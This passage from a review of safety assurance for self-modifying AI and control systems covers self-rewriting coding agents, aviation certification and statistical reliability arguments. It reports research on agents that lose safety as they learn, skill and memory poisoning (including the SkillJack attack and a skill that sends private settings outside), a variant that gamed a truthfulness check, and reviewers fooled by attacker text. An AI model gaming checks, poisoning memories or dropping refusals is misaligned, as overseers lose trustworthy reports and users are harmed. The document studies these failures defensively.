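By late 2026, researchers can keep an adapting classifier from collapsing through the longest tests in common use, and on artificially corrupted images it usually beats the same model without adaptation. It still gets most of the hard images wrong. No method is best in every setting, and the ranking also changes when time is short. Sreeram and colleagues tested systems in which images arrive at a fixed rate and the model misses those that arrive while it is adapting. If it misses half of them, its accuracy on the rest has to double to keep its overall accuracy the same. They also tried gentler limits, such as a penalty for late answers. Under time limits, the method that had won most often without them lost 211 of 240 tests.

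No maker of a safety-critical product appears to have announced an image classifier that uses test-time adaptation, which means retraining itself on unlabelled inputs while in use. Schirmer and colleagues say that silent failures keep these methods from being deployed safely. The FDA's route for automatic updates would be hard to use here, because the maker has to explain how it will establish the right answers, and test-time adaptation is meant for situations in which nobody has them.

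## Software agents that rewrite their own code

A software agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, running commands and editing files. Apart from the model, an agent is mostly ordinary code and text: the instructions it gives the model, the tools the model can call and the order of the steps. An agent that can write code can therefore edit itself. It can also check much of its work by running the code, which an image classifier retraining on unlabelled photographs cannot do.

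### Proof before every change

The strictest rule for such edits is older than today's language models. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. One part of the program works on the task. Another searches for a rewrite together with a proof that

*u*(rewrite now) > *u*(leave the program as it is),

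where *u* is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, after the cost of computing. Leaving the program as it is includes continuing the search, so the proof has to show that rewriting now beats waiting for something better. A rewrite may replace the proof searcher, or even *u* itself, if the old *u* rates the change as an improvement.

Some of these proofs would be short, such as a proof that it is worth taking a moment to install a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine the machine will use for years. But every proof starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program, the rewards and whatever is known about the surroundings, and nobody can write these axioms down for ordinary agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an extra tool for testing code, which may help an agent or confuse it, depending on how its language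 model was trained and which tasks it is given. No known axioms let us predict how a model with billions of parameters will respond to a new tool, or what its users will ask for next week, and a better theorem prover would not supply them.

Even a valid proof covers only what *u* measures. If the reward does not account for privacy, a rewrite that leaks data could be provably useful.

### Testing in place of proof

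The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The agent edits the code around the model, whose parameters stay fixed.

In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then attempts ten programming tasks. If it no longer runs or can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise it joins the archive, even if it does worse than its parent. The system tests promising agents on more tasks, up to 200 in the main experiment.

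The first agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks drawn from SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to existing Python projects, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best. Keeping the whole archive mattered because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents.

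Some of the gain carried over to other conditions. When both agents used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. The improvement looked larger on small tests, however. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score had risen from 14 to 38 per cent, but the gain on the full benchmark was nearly a third smaller.

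Zhang and colleagues report that one SWE-bench run took about two weeks and incurred significant language model fees. They ran everything in isolation, kept every version for inspection and never used the agents in real software development. They saw no evidence of harmful behaviour in the coding runs, but in a side experiment on reducing a model's false statements, one variant gamed the check for those statements.

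Later research systems let agents change more of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which edits its own tools while working on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Newer systems such as Hyperagents also make the procedure for modifying the agent editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

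### Agents that became less safe as they learned

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined what happens to an agent's safety as the agent improves at its task. They studied agents that changed their model, memory, tools or workflow (the arrangement of steps). They call self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution".

In Absolute-Zero, a language model sets itself coding problems and trains on its own attempts. Every Absolute-Zero model tested gave fewer safe answers after training, and the decline was gradual. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

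SE-Agent, a coding agent, built up its memory by drawing strategies from three rounds of SWE-bench tasks. A program called AFlow searched for the workflow, or arrangement of steps, that solved the most coding problems. Both agents then received requests for malicious code from RedCode-Gen, a safety test. As a repair, the researchers told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and added an instruction to pay attention to safety to the workflow's selection step.

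| What changed | Result on RedCode-Gen | Before | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Neither repair restored the original level of safety. Extra safety training for an Absolute-Zero model also failed to restore it, raising the share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent. The new workflow, which had looked innocuous, made three attempts at each request and selected one. The selection step could favour a more detailed answer, and more detailed malicious code can do more harm.

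Memory could also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent stayed stable for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to please customers. In a larger test, several leading models took similar shortcuts in more than 60 per cent of cases when given memories that the researchers had written, and never without them. Because the memories were not from real experience, the figure is little evidence of how often agents would learn this behaviour in practice.

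The tool results show faults passing from one task to the next. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task that required a new tool, then a similar task with a security risk. For example, a tool written to unpack a trusted archive might later have to unpack a malicious one. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases, sometimes because the tool was flawed and sometimes because they used a sound tool carelessly. When the researchers offered agents public code containing hidden malicious parts, the best model refused only 7.28 per cent of the time. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised the refusal rate to 69 per cent.

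### Unsafe skills in released agents

The Gödel machine is a theoretical design, while the Darwin Gödel Machine and the self-improving agents that Shao and colleagues tested are research prototypes. The self-modification that has reached ordinary users is more modest, with some released agents saving "skills", written procedures that they reuse in later tasks.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four released agents: Hermes, OpenClaw, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Hermes has a built-in process for writing and revising skills. The researchers also combined each of the four agents with experimental methods for writing and revising skills. They ran every agent on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the results don't show how Claude Code or Codex behaves with its maker's own models.

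In one example, a user asks an agent to set up a script that sends a project's private settings to a team address, and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts in a fresh copy of the project. The agent follows the saved procedure and sends the private settings to that outside address.

Each of the experiment's 25 task sequences alternated blocks of malicious and harmless tasks, with nine tasks of each kind, followed by three more harmless tasks in a new session. After every task, the researchers erased the files and the conversation and kept only the skills. They had checked that an agent without saved skills handled the harmless tasks safely, so any harm in those tasks should have come from the skills.

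All 21 combinations of agent and method wrote unsafe skills, and in 15 of them the harm carried over into the new session. Half of the learning tasks were malicious, far more than most users would supply. The experiment therefore shows that harm can carry over between sessions, but does not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

Mao and colleagues also built a repair system, SafeEvolve, and tested it on OpenClaw. A critic marks the unsafe passages in a new skill, and a second component deletes or narrows them but can't add text. The system later retires skills that repeatedly appear in harmful tasks. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3 to 4 per cent of tasks. This was a larger improvement than Shao and colleagues got from warnings, perhaps because SafeEvolve removes the fault from storage. SafeEvolve also removed some steps that later tasks needed, so the researchers made a variant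 that replays harmless tasks before accepting a repair. The variant kept the agent more useful and cut harm by 16 percentage points.

### Does passing a benchmark show that a repair is safe?

There is a reasonable argument for accepting a repair that passes a task benchmark. The tests are objective, a change that breaks the agent usually lowers its score, and some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains carried over to models and tasks it had not trained on. If an agent does its job at least as well after a repair as before, the repair seems not to have damaged it.

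In *DoppelVet*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in simple simulated worlds where they could run every possible program. In one world, an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. Four programs got there in five moves and scored 50 on the task, but two of them displaced the sushi. An acceptance test that uses only the score and the number of moves would accept all four or reject all four, whatever its threshold. Four of the six worlds had programs with equal scores but unequal safety.

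The researchers then let 464 programs update themselves ten times under different acceptance tests. One test was the gate from *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026), in which several critics examine each change before the agent can use it. The researchers' own method, DoppelVet, looks for a second update with the same task score but visibly different behaviour. It runs both updates from the same starting point and asks a language model which is riskier.

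| Acceptance test | Accepted a harmful update | Became less safe at some point | Less safe at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score and number of moves | 47.4% | 30.4% | 7.8% |
| A model judges each update alone | 19.4% | 10.8% | 4.7% |
| Several critics judge each update alone | 12.7% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| DoppelVet | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% |

Most of the programs that became less safe recovered after later updates, but an agent in real use could have done harm in the meantime. DoppelVet's comparison helped less in a more realistic setting, where customer-service agents chose which memories to keep. It reduced the share of conversations with policy violations only from 22.7 to 19.3 per cent. Duan and colleagues also point out that the safer of two updates may still be unsafe.

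The skills experiment supports the same conclusion for larger agents. Learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17, so at least 11 combinations became both more useful and more dangerous. Passing a task benchmark is good evidence that a repair works on similar tasks, but it is not reliable evidence about harms the benchmark does not measure.

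Adding safety tests helps if they trigger the fault. Six of the 21 combinations carried no harm into the new session even though all of them had written unsafe skills. A test of behaviour in that session alone would have passed those six.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test can judge every update correctly for programs in general. Suppose that success means printing 1 and the current program prints 0. A new program could run the acceptance test on itself, then print 0 if the test approves it and 1 if the test rejects it. Approval would let through a program no better than the old one, and rejection would block a real improvement. Every test that always reaches a verdict fails on some program of this kind. A test can still avoid all bad updates by being cautious, as the Gödel machine does when it ignores improvements it cannot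 prove.

With a time limit and a finite list of candidates, a test can reliably find updates that raise a fixed score. But Moser and colleagues show that the score can rise in every round while true performance falls. Suppose users need an agent to do 100 things and the benchmark covers 10 of them. At first the agent can do 5 of those 10 and 70 of the other 90. If each of five updates gains one benchmark task and breaks two tasks outside the benchmark, the benchmark score rises from 50 to 100 per cent while the total number of tasks the agent can do falls from 75 to 70.

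### Sandboxes and acceptance rules

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The Darwin Gödel Machine's sandbox restricted network access and stopped runs that took too long. This protects the outside world during testing, but any faults in an accepted change remain when it is used outside the sandbox. In the skills experiment, using a new container for every task did not prevent harm, because the skills passed from one container to the next. Malicious code may also stay inactive until it receives a particular input, which a sandbox test may never supply.

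Acceptance tests are imperfect but often much better than accepting every change. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that improve themselves, describes an experiment in which one agent repeatedly revised the software around a robot agent. Accepting every revision made the robot agent worse within a few rounds. Accepting a revision only if it beat the current version raised success on new simulated tasks from 51 to 67 per cent. In another simulation, however, a very cautious test rejected every update, and the system learned better in separate runs that accepted every update.

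Repeated testing also gives useless changes more chances to pass by luck. If each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, about four out of 80 will get through. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the risk of error across the whole series of changes. Dividing a total risk of 5 per cent equally among 80 changes would give each useless change about a 0.06 per cent chance of passing. That is much safer, but it requires more test data and rejects more real improvements.

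Proof is still possible for narrower claims. *SEVerA* (2026) describes a method that accepts an agent program only after proving that it obeys rules written in advance, whatever values its adjustable parameters take. The method doesn't have to prove that the program is an improvement. The guarantee depends on axioms that the user supplies. As with a verified fallback, somebody also has to define unacceptable behaviour exactly, which is harder for an agent that answers email than for a car that must not hit an obstacle.

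The agent also must not be able to damage the test. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated robot that wrote and saved its own program for recognising success. The program counted 699 later attempts as successes, but 91 per cent of them were failures. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6 per cent, compared with 15.5 and 23.6 per cent for two similar runs without the program. An unintentional error in the test was enough to corrupt what the robot learned afterwards.

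### When one revision invalidates an earlier safety assumption

A safeguard can stop working because something else has changed. Luo and colleagues list the assumptions that each kind of revision puts at risk. A robot's new control program may issue commands outside the limits the safety guard was designed to handle. A revised success test may hide a failure that an earlier check would have caught. A revised routine for resetting the robot between attempts may leave it in a position from which it can't recover.

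These changes can combine. In a hypothetical example from Luo and colleagues, a robot crushes an object while practising, and its revised reset routine leaves the object out of reach. If the success detector misses the damage, the robot keeps the episode as useful experience. Luo and colleagues recommend recording, for every change, which safeguards depend on the changed part and which of those safeguards have been rechecked.

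An assumption can also fail when the agent reuses a component unchanged. In one of Shao and colleagues' cases, an agent wrote a tool to find personal details such as names and phone numbers in customer records. It later used the same tool on medical records, but the tool missed ages and postcodes that could identify patients, so these stayed in the records.

### Rollback and inherited faults

The archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine records which agent produced each new version, so a researcher can trace a bad change to its source and return to an earlier version. This works well if the fault stays in one place. Suppose, however, that version 3 of an agent writes a faulty tool, version 5 copies part of it into another tool, and version 8 summarises both in its memory. Deleting the original tool leaves the copy and the summary. Restoring version 2 removes all three, but also every useful change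 made since. Periodically resetting an image classifier has the same drawback.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes an attack called SkillJack that exploits this weakness. The attacker plants false records from which an agent derives a skill. In 80 per cent of cases, the attack still worked after the records had been deleted. Chen and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims a successful rollback should state which descendants of the fault they found, repaired and tested, and which they could not reach.

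They found plenty of work on deciding which changes to accept and on containing harm locally, but little on repairing what later versions inherit. Luo and colleagues repeat this finding in their review of robots, although the evidence comes from language-model agents. Restoring a robot's old software also won't mend a broken gripper. The restored software may itself fail if an old control program doesn't work with a newer memory format, so Luo and colleagues recommend restoring compatible sets of components together.

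A version history is also less useful if the agent does not keep a record of where it learned things. A remark on a web page can become a line in a summary and then a rule that the agent follows. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, labelling each memory with the actions it could authorise reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9 per cent to none in 350 pairs of cases. Success on authorised tasks hardly changed. The experiment did not test whether the labels would also help to repair an agent that had already acted on a bad memory.

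### Human approval

A person can catch problems that no automatic test covers, given time to look. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced about six versions a day, few enough for a researcher to read. An agent that serves thousands of users and revises its skills after every three tasks would produce far too many. Luo and colleagues suggest reserving human attention for irreversible actions, unfamiliar situations, conflicting evidence about success and any change to a safety component. They also want to keep the emergency stop and the authority to approve changes outside the agent's control.

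Reviewers still depend on what the system shows them. Chen and colleagues describe tests in which automatic reviewers identified an action as high-risk but approved it, because the agent's software had presented an attacker's text as the user's request. A person reading the same record could make the same mistake.

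## Why evidence about one version does not cover the next

Anyone who approves a change to a running system needs evidence about the next version, but most of the available evidence is about earlier ones. Engineers call the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety "assurance". If a system stays the same, assurance can build up over years of use, but each time the system modifies itself, somebody has to ask how much of that assurance still applies.

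### What failure-free hours can show

If a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for *n* hours without a failure is *e* to the power −λ*n*. After a test of *n* hours with no failures, engineers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would have given such a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is

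λ ≈ 3/*n*.

| Failure-free hours | Highest failure rate not ruled out, per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 |
| 3 billion | 0.000000001 |

The last row is the target for catastrophic failures in airliners. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that regulators want these failures to be so rare that nobody expects one in the whole working life of an aircraft type, which may be up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, so even a thousand copies running day and night would need more than three centuries to accumulate that much operating time.

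Two papers from 1993 established that testing alone cannot show that a system meets such targets: *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. Littlewood and Strigini gave the rule that if all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. By that rule, the airliner target needs a billion hours of testing instead of three billion, because even odds are a weaker requirement than 95 per cent confidence.

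Even modest targets are hard to demonstrate. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that to show a failure rate of one in a thousand, testers must draw cases at random from the real mix of situations and have a correct way to judge each result.

These hours are evidence only about the version that ran them. A controller that changes itself every hour has one hour of evidence per version, which leaves it in the top row of the table. A fleet collects evidence faster if every member gets the same change. A thousand cars running the same new software collect a thousand hours in an hour, enough to rule out failure rates above 0.003 per hour. But a thousand insulin pumps that each adjust to their own wearer are, strictly, a thousand versions. Their maker can pool the hours only with evidence that the differences between the pumps don't matter.

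Even a small change to software can invalidate most of the evidence about it. A slightly thicker beam is slightly stronger, but small changes to software do not generally have small effects. In two of the Cessna Citation trials, a controller failed because one estimated number had the wrong sign.

Airliners meet their target, but their makers get most of their confidence from understanding the design. Engineers trace each requirement down to the code that fulfils it and use testing as a supplement. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains that this does not work even for a neural network that never changes, because nobody can trace thousands of weights back to requirements. If the network changes in service, engineers also can't rely on the hours of testing done on the earlier version.

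### Assuring the process of change

When no version of a system lasts long enough to test, a safety claim has to be about the process that produces the versions. Engineers make these claims in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a top claim, such as "this system is acceptably safe", to supporting claims and then to evidence. For a self-modifying system, the assurance case has to argue that every change the system accepts will leave it acceptably safe.

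One could test that claim by counting updates instead of hours. After 1,000 updates with none harmful, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit of 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent, on the chance that an update does harm. A system that updates itself hourly makes 8,760 updates a year, so a clean record of 1,000 is compatible with about 26 harmful updates in the coming year. Even this estimate is generous, because it treats updates as independent trials when each one builds on the last and may inherit its faults.

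The count also depends on the monitor recognising harmful updates. If it catches only half of them, the upper limit doubles. If it can't recognise a certain kind of harm at all, even a million clean updates provide no evidence about that kind of harm. The assurance case therefore has to cover both the monitor and the standard of correctness it applies.

Experience in aviation suggests that a safety standard is more likely to be flawed than the check that software meets it. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements. They attribute the software-related accidents to flaws in the requirements or in the hazard analysis behind them, even though people spend years writing and debating those requirements before anyone flies. A self-modifying system applies its standard unsupervised, possibly thousands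 of times, and none of those checks will catch a hazard that the standard omits.

The FAA and NASA have been exploring a way of organising such arguments around three properties, which they call intent, correctness and innocuity. For an update meant to make an aircraft's route planner use less fuel, intent holds if "less fuel, within these limits" is what the airline needs. Correctness holds if the new planner achieves it, and innocuity holds if nothing else about the planner has changed for the worse. A test written from the requirement can show whether the planner is correct, but finding an unwanted side effect means looking for behaviour that the requirement doesn't cover. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI.

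The case should also cover how updates are delivered. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

### One symptom, several causes

A self-correcting system usually detects a problem when a measurement differs from its prediction, but the difference rarely identifies the cause. For example, a drone might command a turn and predict a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², but measure 4. One of its motors may be damaged, the air may be thinner than usual, the sensor may be reading 20 per cent low, or an attacker may be feeding the drone false data.

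If the motor is weak or the air is thin, the drone should command 25 per cent more force. If the sensor is wrong, the same correction makes the drone turn at 6.25 m/s² while the sensor reports the intended 5. The correction has created a fault in a drone that was turning correctly, and the monitor records a success because it uses the same sensor. If an attacker controls the reading, the attacker controls what the drone learns.

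The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 began with a mistake of this kind, although the software didn't learn. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the crashes as a failure of requirements, because Boeing had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor.

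With one sensor, all four explanations predict the same reading, so a better algorithm can't tell them apart. A second, independent sensor can expose a broken one, but it helps less against an attacker who can reach both, and it can't distinguish a weak motor from thin air. That distinction matters less in flight, because both call for more force, but after landing somebody has to decide whether to replace the motor. A designer only needs to separate the causes that need different responses. If the system can't do that, it has no good grounds for a lasting change, though it may still have to act immediately to stay in the air.

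### Limits that stay fixed

The oldest approach to the assurance problem is to let the learner change freely within fixed limits. The monitor in a Simplex system enforces such limits, and NASA's rocket controller has them built in. If the limits are right, and something outside the learner enforces them whatever the learner commands, the safety argument still holds after every update.

The argument holds only if engineers can express safety as limits on quantities the machine measures reliably, and if one set of limits suits all conditions. The example of the car on the wet road makes the second assumption doubtful. So far, each piece of evidence supports only part of the argument. The F-16's guard has saved aircraft, but it monitors human pilots. The rocket controller flew on a mission where little went wrong, and retraining behind a verified guard has worked in simulation.

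Test evidence about a guard also depends partly on the version of the learner it was guarding. If a learner issues a dangerous command once in 100 hours and the guard misses one such command in 10,000, a dangerous command gets through once in a million hours. If an update makes the learner issue dangerous commands hourly, one gets through every 10,000 hours, even though the guard has not changed. The update may also produce commands unlike any in the guard's tests, and then the one-in-10,000 figure no longer applies. Only a guard proved correct for every possible command avoids both problems.

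The FAA lists this kind of runtime checking as a research topic and raises difficult questions about it, including why a backup that can guarantee safe behaviour is not the main system. Usually the backup can only brake, level the wings or switch off a pump, so it can guarantee that the system avoids harm but not that it completes the task.

### Proofs about the learning rule

Engineers can also prove a property of the rule by which a system changes, and the proof holds for every version the rule can produce. Researchers in adaptive control published such proofs around 1980, showing that, for a machine described by certain equations, the controller's settings would stay within bounds and its errors would shrink toward zero.

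Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani and colleagues soon showed that the proofs, though mathematically correct, did not cover machines that differed from the equations they assumed. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), they simulated adaptive controllers on a machine with some fast motion that the proofs had left out. Certain oscillating commands, or a small persistent disturbance in the measurements, made the controller's gain drift upwards until the machine became unstable.

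Later designers added protections such as caps and dead zones. NASA's F-15 had both, along with a proof that its weights would stay bounded, but it still developed a roll oscillation. Relying on such a proof means assuming that the model of the machine is good enough and that the proved property is the one that matters. These proofs have worked best for machines with well-understood equations and few adjustable numbers. For deep image classifiers, the limits that Ariq and colleagues could prove were so loose that their rule rejected every update.

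### Checking each version before it runs

A system can hold back each change until it passes a full check. Regulators already treat updates that a maker prepares in the laboratory this way. The FAA observes that the time needed for the safety work limits how often a maker can release a new version. An automated check would shorten that time.

The approach assumes that engineers can specify the required properties exactly, that the check finishes before the surroundings change, and that the old version is safe enough to run during the check. The last assumption fails for an aircraft that has just lost part of a wing, because the old controller may lose control of it within seconds.

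*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, was an early demonstration. It proved properties of neural networks, with 300 neurons each, from an experimental system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. One property was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A few of the proofs took more than a day. Newer tools are much faster and can handle larger networks, so computing time is becoming less of an obstacle than defining the property. "Straight ahead and approaching" is easy to define from distances, angles and speeds, but nobody can define in the same way which arrangements of camera pixels show a pedestrian.

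Where such a check is possible, it turns a continuously learning system into a series of fixed versions, each with its own evidence, but the system adapts somewhat more slowly.

### Assurance cases that change with the system

An assurance case written before release contains assumptions about what will happen afterwards. In *Runtime Certification* (2008), John Rushby suggested that monitors should check some of these assumptions while the system runs, so that part of the certification happens during operation. For example, if the case for a robot assumes that the floor is never slippery, a wheel sensor can check for slipping every second, and the robot can stop if it detects any. Rushby proposed this as a framework and had not yet built such a system.

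*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2018), by Radu Calinescu, Danny Weyns and colleagues, describes ENTRUST, their method for completing an assurance case while the software runs. Engineers first verify the parts of the software that will stay fixed, and write an assurance case with gaps where the evidence will depend on conditions in use. During operation, the software measures those conditions and puts the values into a mathematical model of the system. It calculates which available configurations would meet the requirements and switches to one of them. The calculation then goes into the assurance case as the missing evidence.

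ENTRUST was tested on currency-trading software and on a simulated underwater vehicle that could change its speed and switch its sensors on and off. When one of the vehicle's sensors slowed down or failed, the controller looked for another combination of speed and sensors that would still collect enough data within the energy limit. If it found none within two seconds, the vehicle stopped and waited. The vehicle was fail-correct as long as it could support a new configuration with evidence, and fail-safe otherwise.

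This is perhaps the most complete demonstration of an assurance case that is updated as the system changes, but the vehicle's changes were easy to justify. It chose among configurations that engineers had defined, using a model whose structure they had also defined, so only the numbers were new. The software filled in the blanks in an argument but could not judge whether the argument still made sense. If a fishing net lay in the vehicle's path and the model did not include nets, the assurance case would still look complete.

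### Carrying confidence from one version to the next

If engineers know nothing about a system except its test record, they need an impractical amount of testing to show that it is highly reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which combines the test record with confidence gained from studying the design.

If engineers are 95 per cent confident after such study that the system contains no relevant faults, and it then runs for *n* hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another 10*n* hours without one is at least about 96 per cent. Without the prior confidence, the reasoning behind Littlewood and Strigini's rule gives a chance of one in eleven, or 9 per cent. The 96 per cent figure assumes that a fault, if there is one, causes failures at the rate that makes the prediction worst. That rate is neither very high nor very low,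 because faults that cause frequent failures would already have shown up, and very rare ones are unlikely to matter in the next 10*n* hours.

A maker can use this tenfold credit in stages. If the first few machines will run for 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to release them. That year's experience then supports running more machines for longer. Koopman objects that early users bear more of the risk, though he accepts the method when the prior confidence is well founded. The method also assumes that the future will resemble the past, and Bloomfield and Rushby list software updates among the things that can invalidate that assumption.

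The effect of frequent updates is easy to estimate. If each one has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a fault, then after *k* updates the confidence that there is none falls to

0.95 × 0.99ᵏ.

After 50 updates it is about 57 per cent. A system that changes itself hourly makes 50 updates in about two days, and the hours it ran before the latest update provide no evidence about a fault introduced by that update.

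This leaves out the faults that updates remove, and removing them is the purpose of a fail-correct system. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. This supports correction, but it concerns repairs like those airlines make, where someone reports an incident, investigators look for the cause, and engineers design a remedy. When a machine makes a repair after a false alarm, there is no fault to remove, and the repair may introduce one.

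Even if we are sure that the new version is better than the old, we have to use the old version's record with care. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (2020), Bev Littlewood, Kizito Salako and colleagues found that taking the old system's estimated reliability as the starting point for the new one can produce overconfidence after testing.

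In an invented example, the old version had an even chance of being perfect or of failing on average once every ten hours. The new version has an even chance of being perfect or of failing on average once every 1,000 hours. It is clearly an improvement, but any faults it still has take longer to find by testing. Both versions run for 100 hours without a failure. This is nearly conclusive evidence that the old version is perfect, because a faulty one would almost certainly have failed by then. Its expected failure rate drops from 0.05 to about 0.0000045 per hour. The same result is weak evidence for the new version, because a faulty one would usually survive 100 hours too. Its expected rate drops only from 0.0005 to about 0.00048 per hour. Someone who used the old version's starting odds to judge the new version would underestimate its expected failure rate by a factor of about 100.

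Statistical methods can therefore justify extending some confidence from one version to the next when updates are occasional and well understood. They provide little justification when updates are hourly, unless something else limits what an update can do.

None of these approaches covers every case. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks for aircraft, cites a review of machine learning in general, which also found that formal proofs, monitoring in use and restrictions on a system's structure each meet only some of the requirements for certification.

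### Learned and learning AI

The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. The distinction depends on who controls the algorithm. The FAA relies on designers to take responsibility for what they build, which is harder with a learning system because the designer must answer for a process whose results nobody has seen yet.

The FAA expects its existing regulations on aircraft equipment to be adequate for learned AI, although the industry needs new methods to show that it complies with them. Every retrained version has to go through the safety process again. In 2024 the agency thought that agreed methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

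The FAA treats learning AI as a low-priority research topic. It expected the technology to remain at the "discovery" stage for more than three years and wanted further research before starting focused work. It warns that a learning system may pick up information that is inaccurate or doesn't generalise, and may gradually lose the safety it started with. It also suggests that learning systems may need new regulations, with active monitoring of their performance or repeated certification.

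The FAA plans to gain experience first with small drones, experimental aircraft and functions whose failure would be minor. This is sensible, but it leaves open whether evidence from minor functions can be scaled up to critical ones.

### European aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been similarly cautious. According to slides NASA presented in 2021, EASA's first AI guidance targeted "supervised, off-line learning", which means training on labelled examples before the system enters service.

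Even AI that stays fixed faces restrictions in aviation. Engineers give each function an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would at first accept machine learning only below level B, and only at level D for models trained on unlabelled data. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that researchers have reconciled machine learning with conventional methods up to level C for a few applications, such as recognising runway signs.

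In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with comments open until 10 March 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post on European drone rules, the proposal excludes both systems that learn in service and systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

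Together, these exclusions rule out self-modification where it might do the most good. The proposal would exclude a controller that relearns how to fly a damaged aircraft, both because a failure of flight control can be catastrophic and because the controller would be learning in service. Regulators have a fair reason for this, since a wrong correction in such a function would also do the most harm.

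EASA (2026) released a further concept paper in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and "advanced automation", in which a person may be remote or absent. A maker can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it, so including reinforcement learning does not mean that EASA accepts learning in service. Neither EASA's announcement nor the summary of its work that it prepared for a September conference of Asian and Pacific regulators mentions learning in service or gives any sign that the exclusion has ended.

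The June paper does contain ideas that a learning system would need. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters, explains that EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, and instead aims to keep the uncertainty within known bounds. Where no person is watching, an independent system would do the oversight. Makers could also gather evidence in "shadow operations". Hours of shadow operation add up for a fixed system, but if the system keeps learning, they would again belong to versions that no longer exist.

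### The EU AI Act

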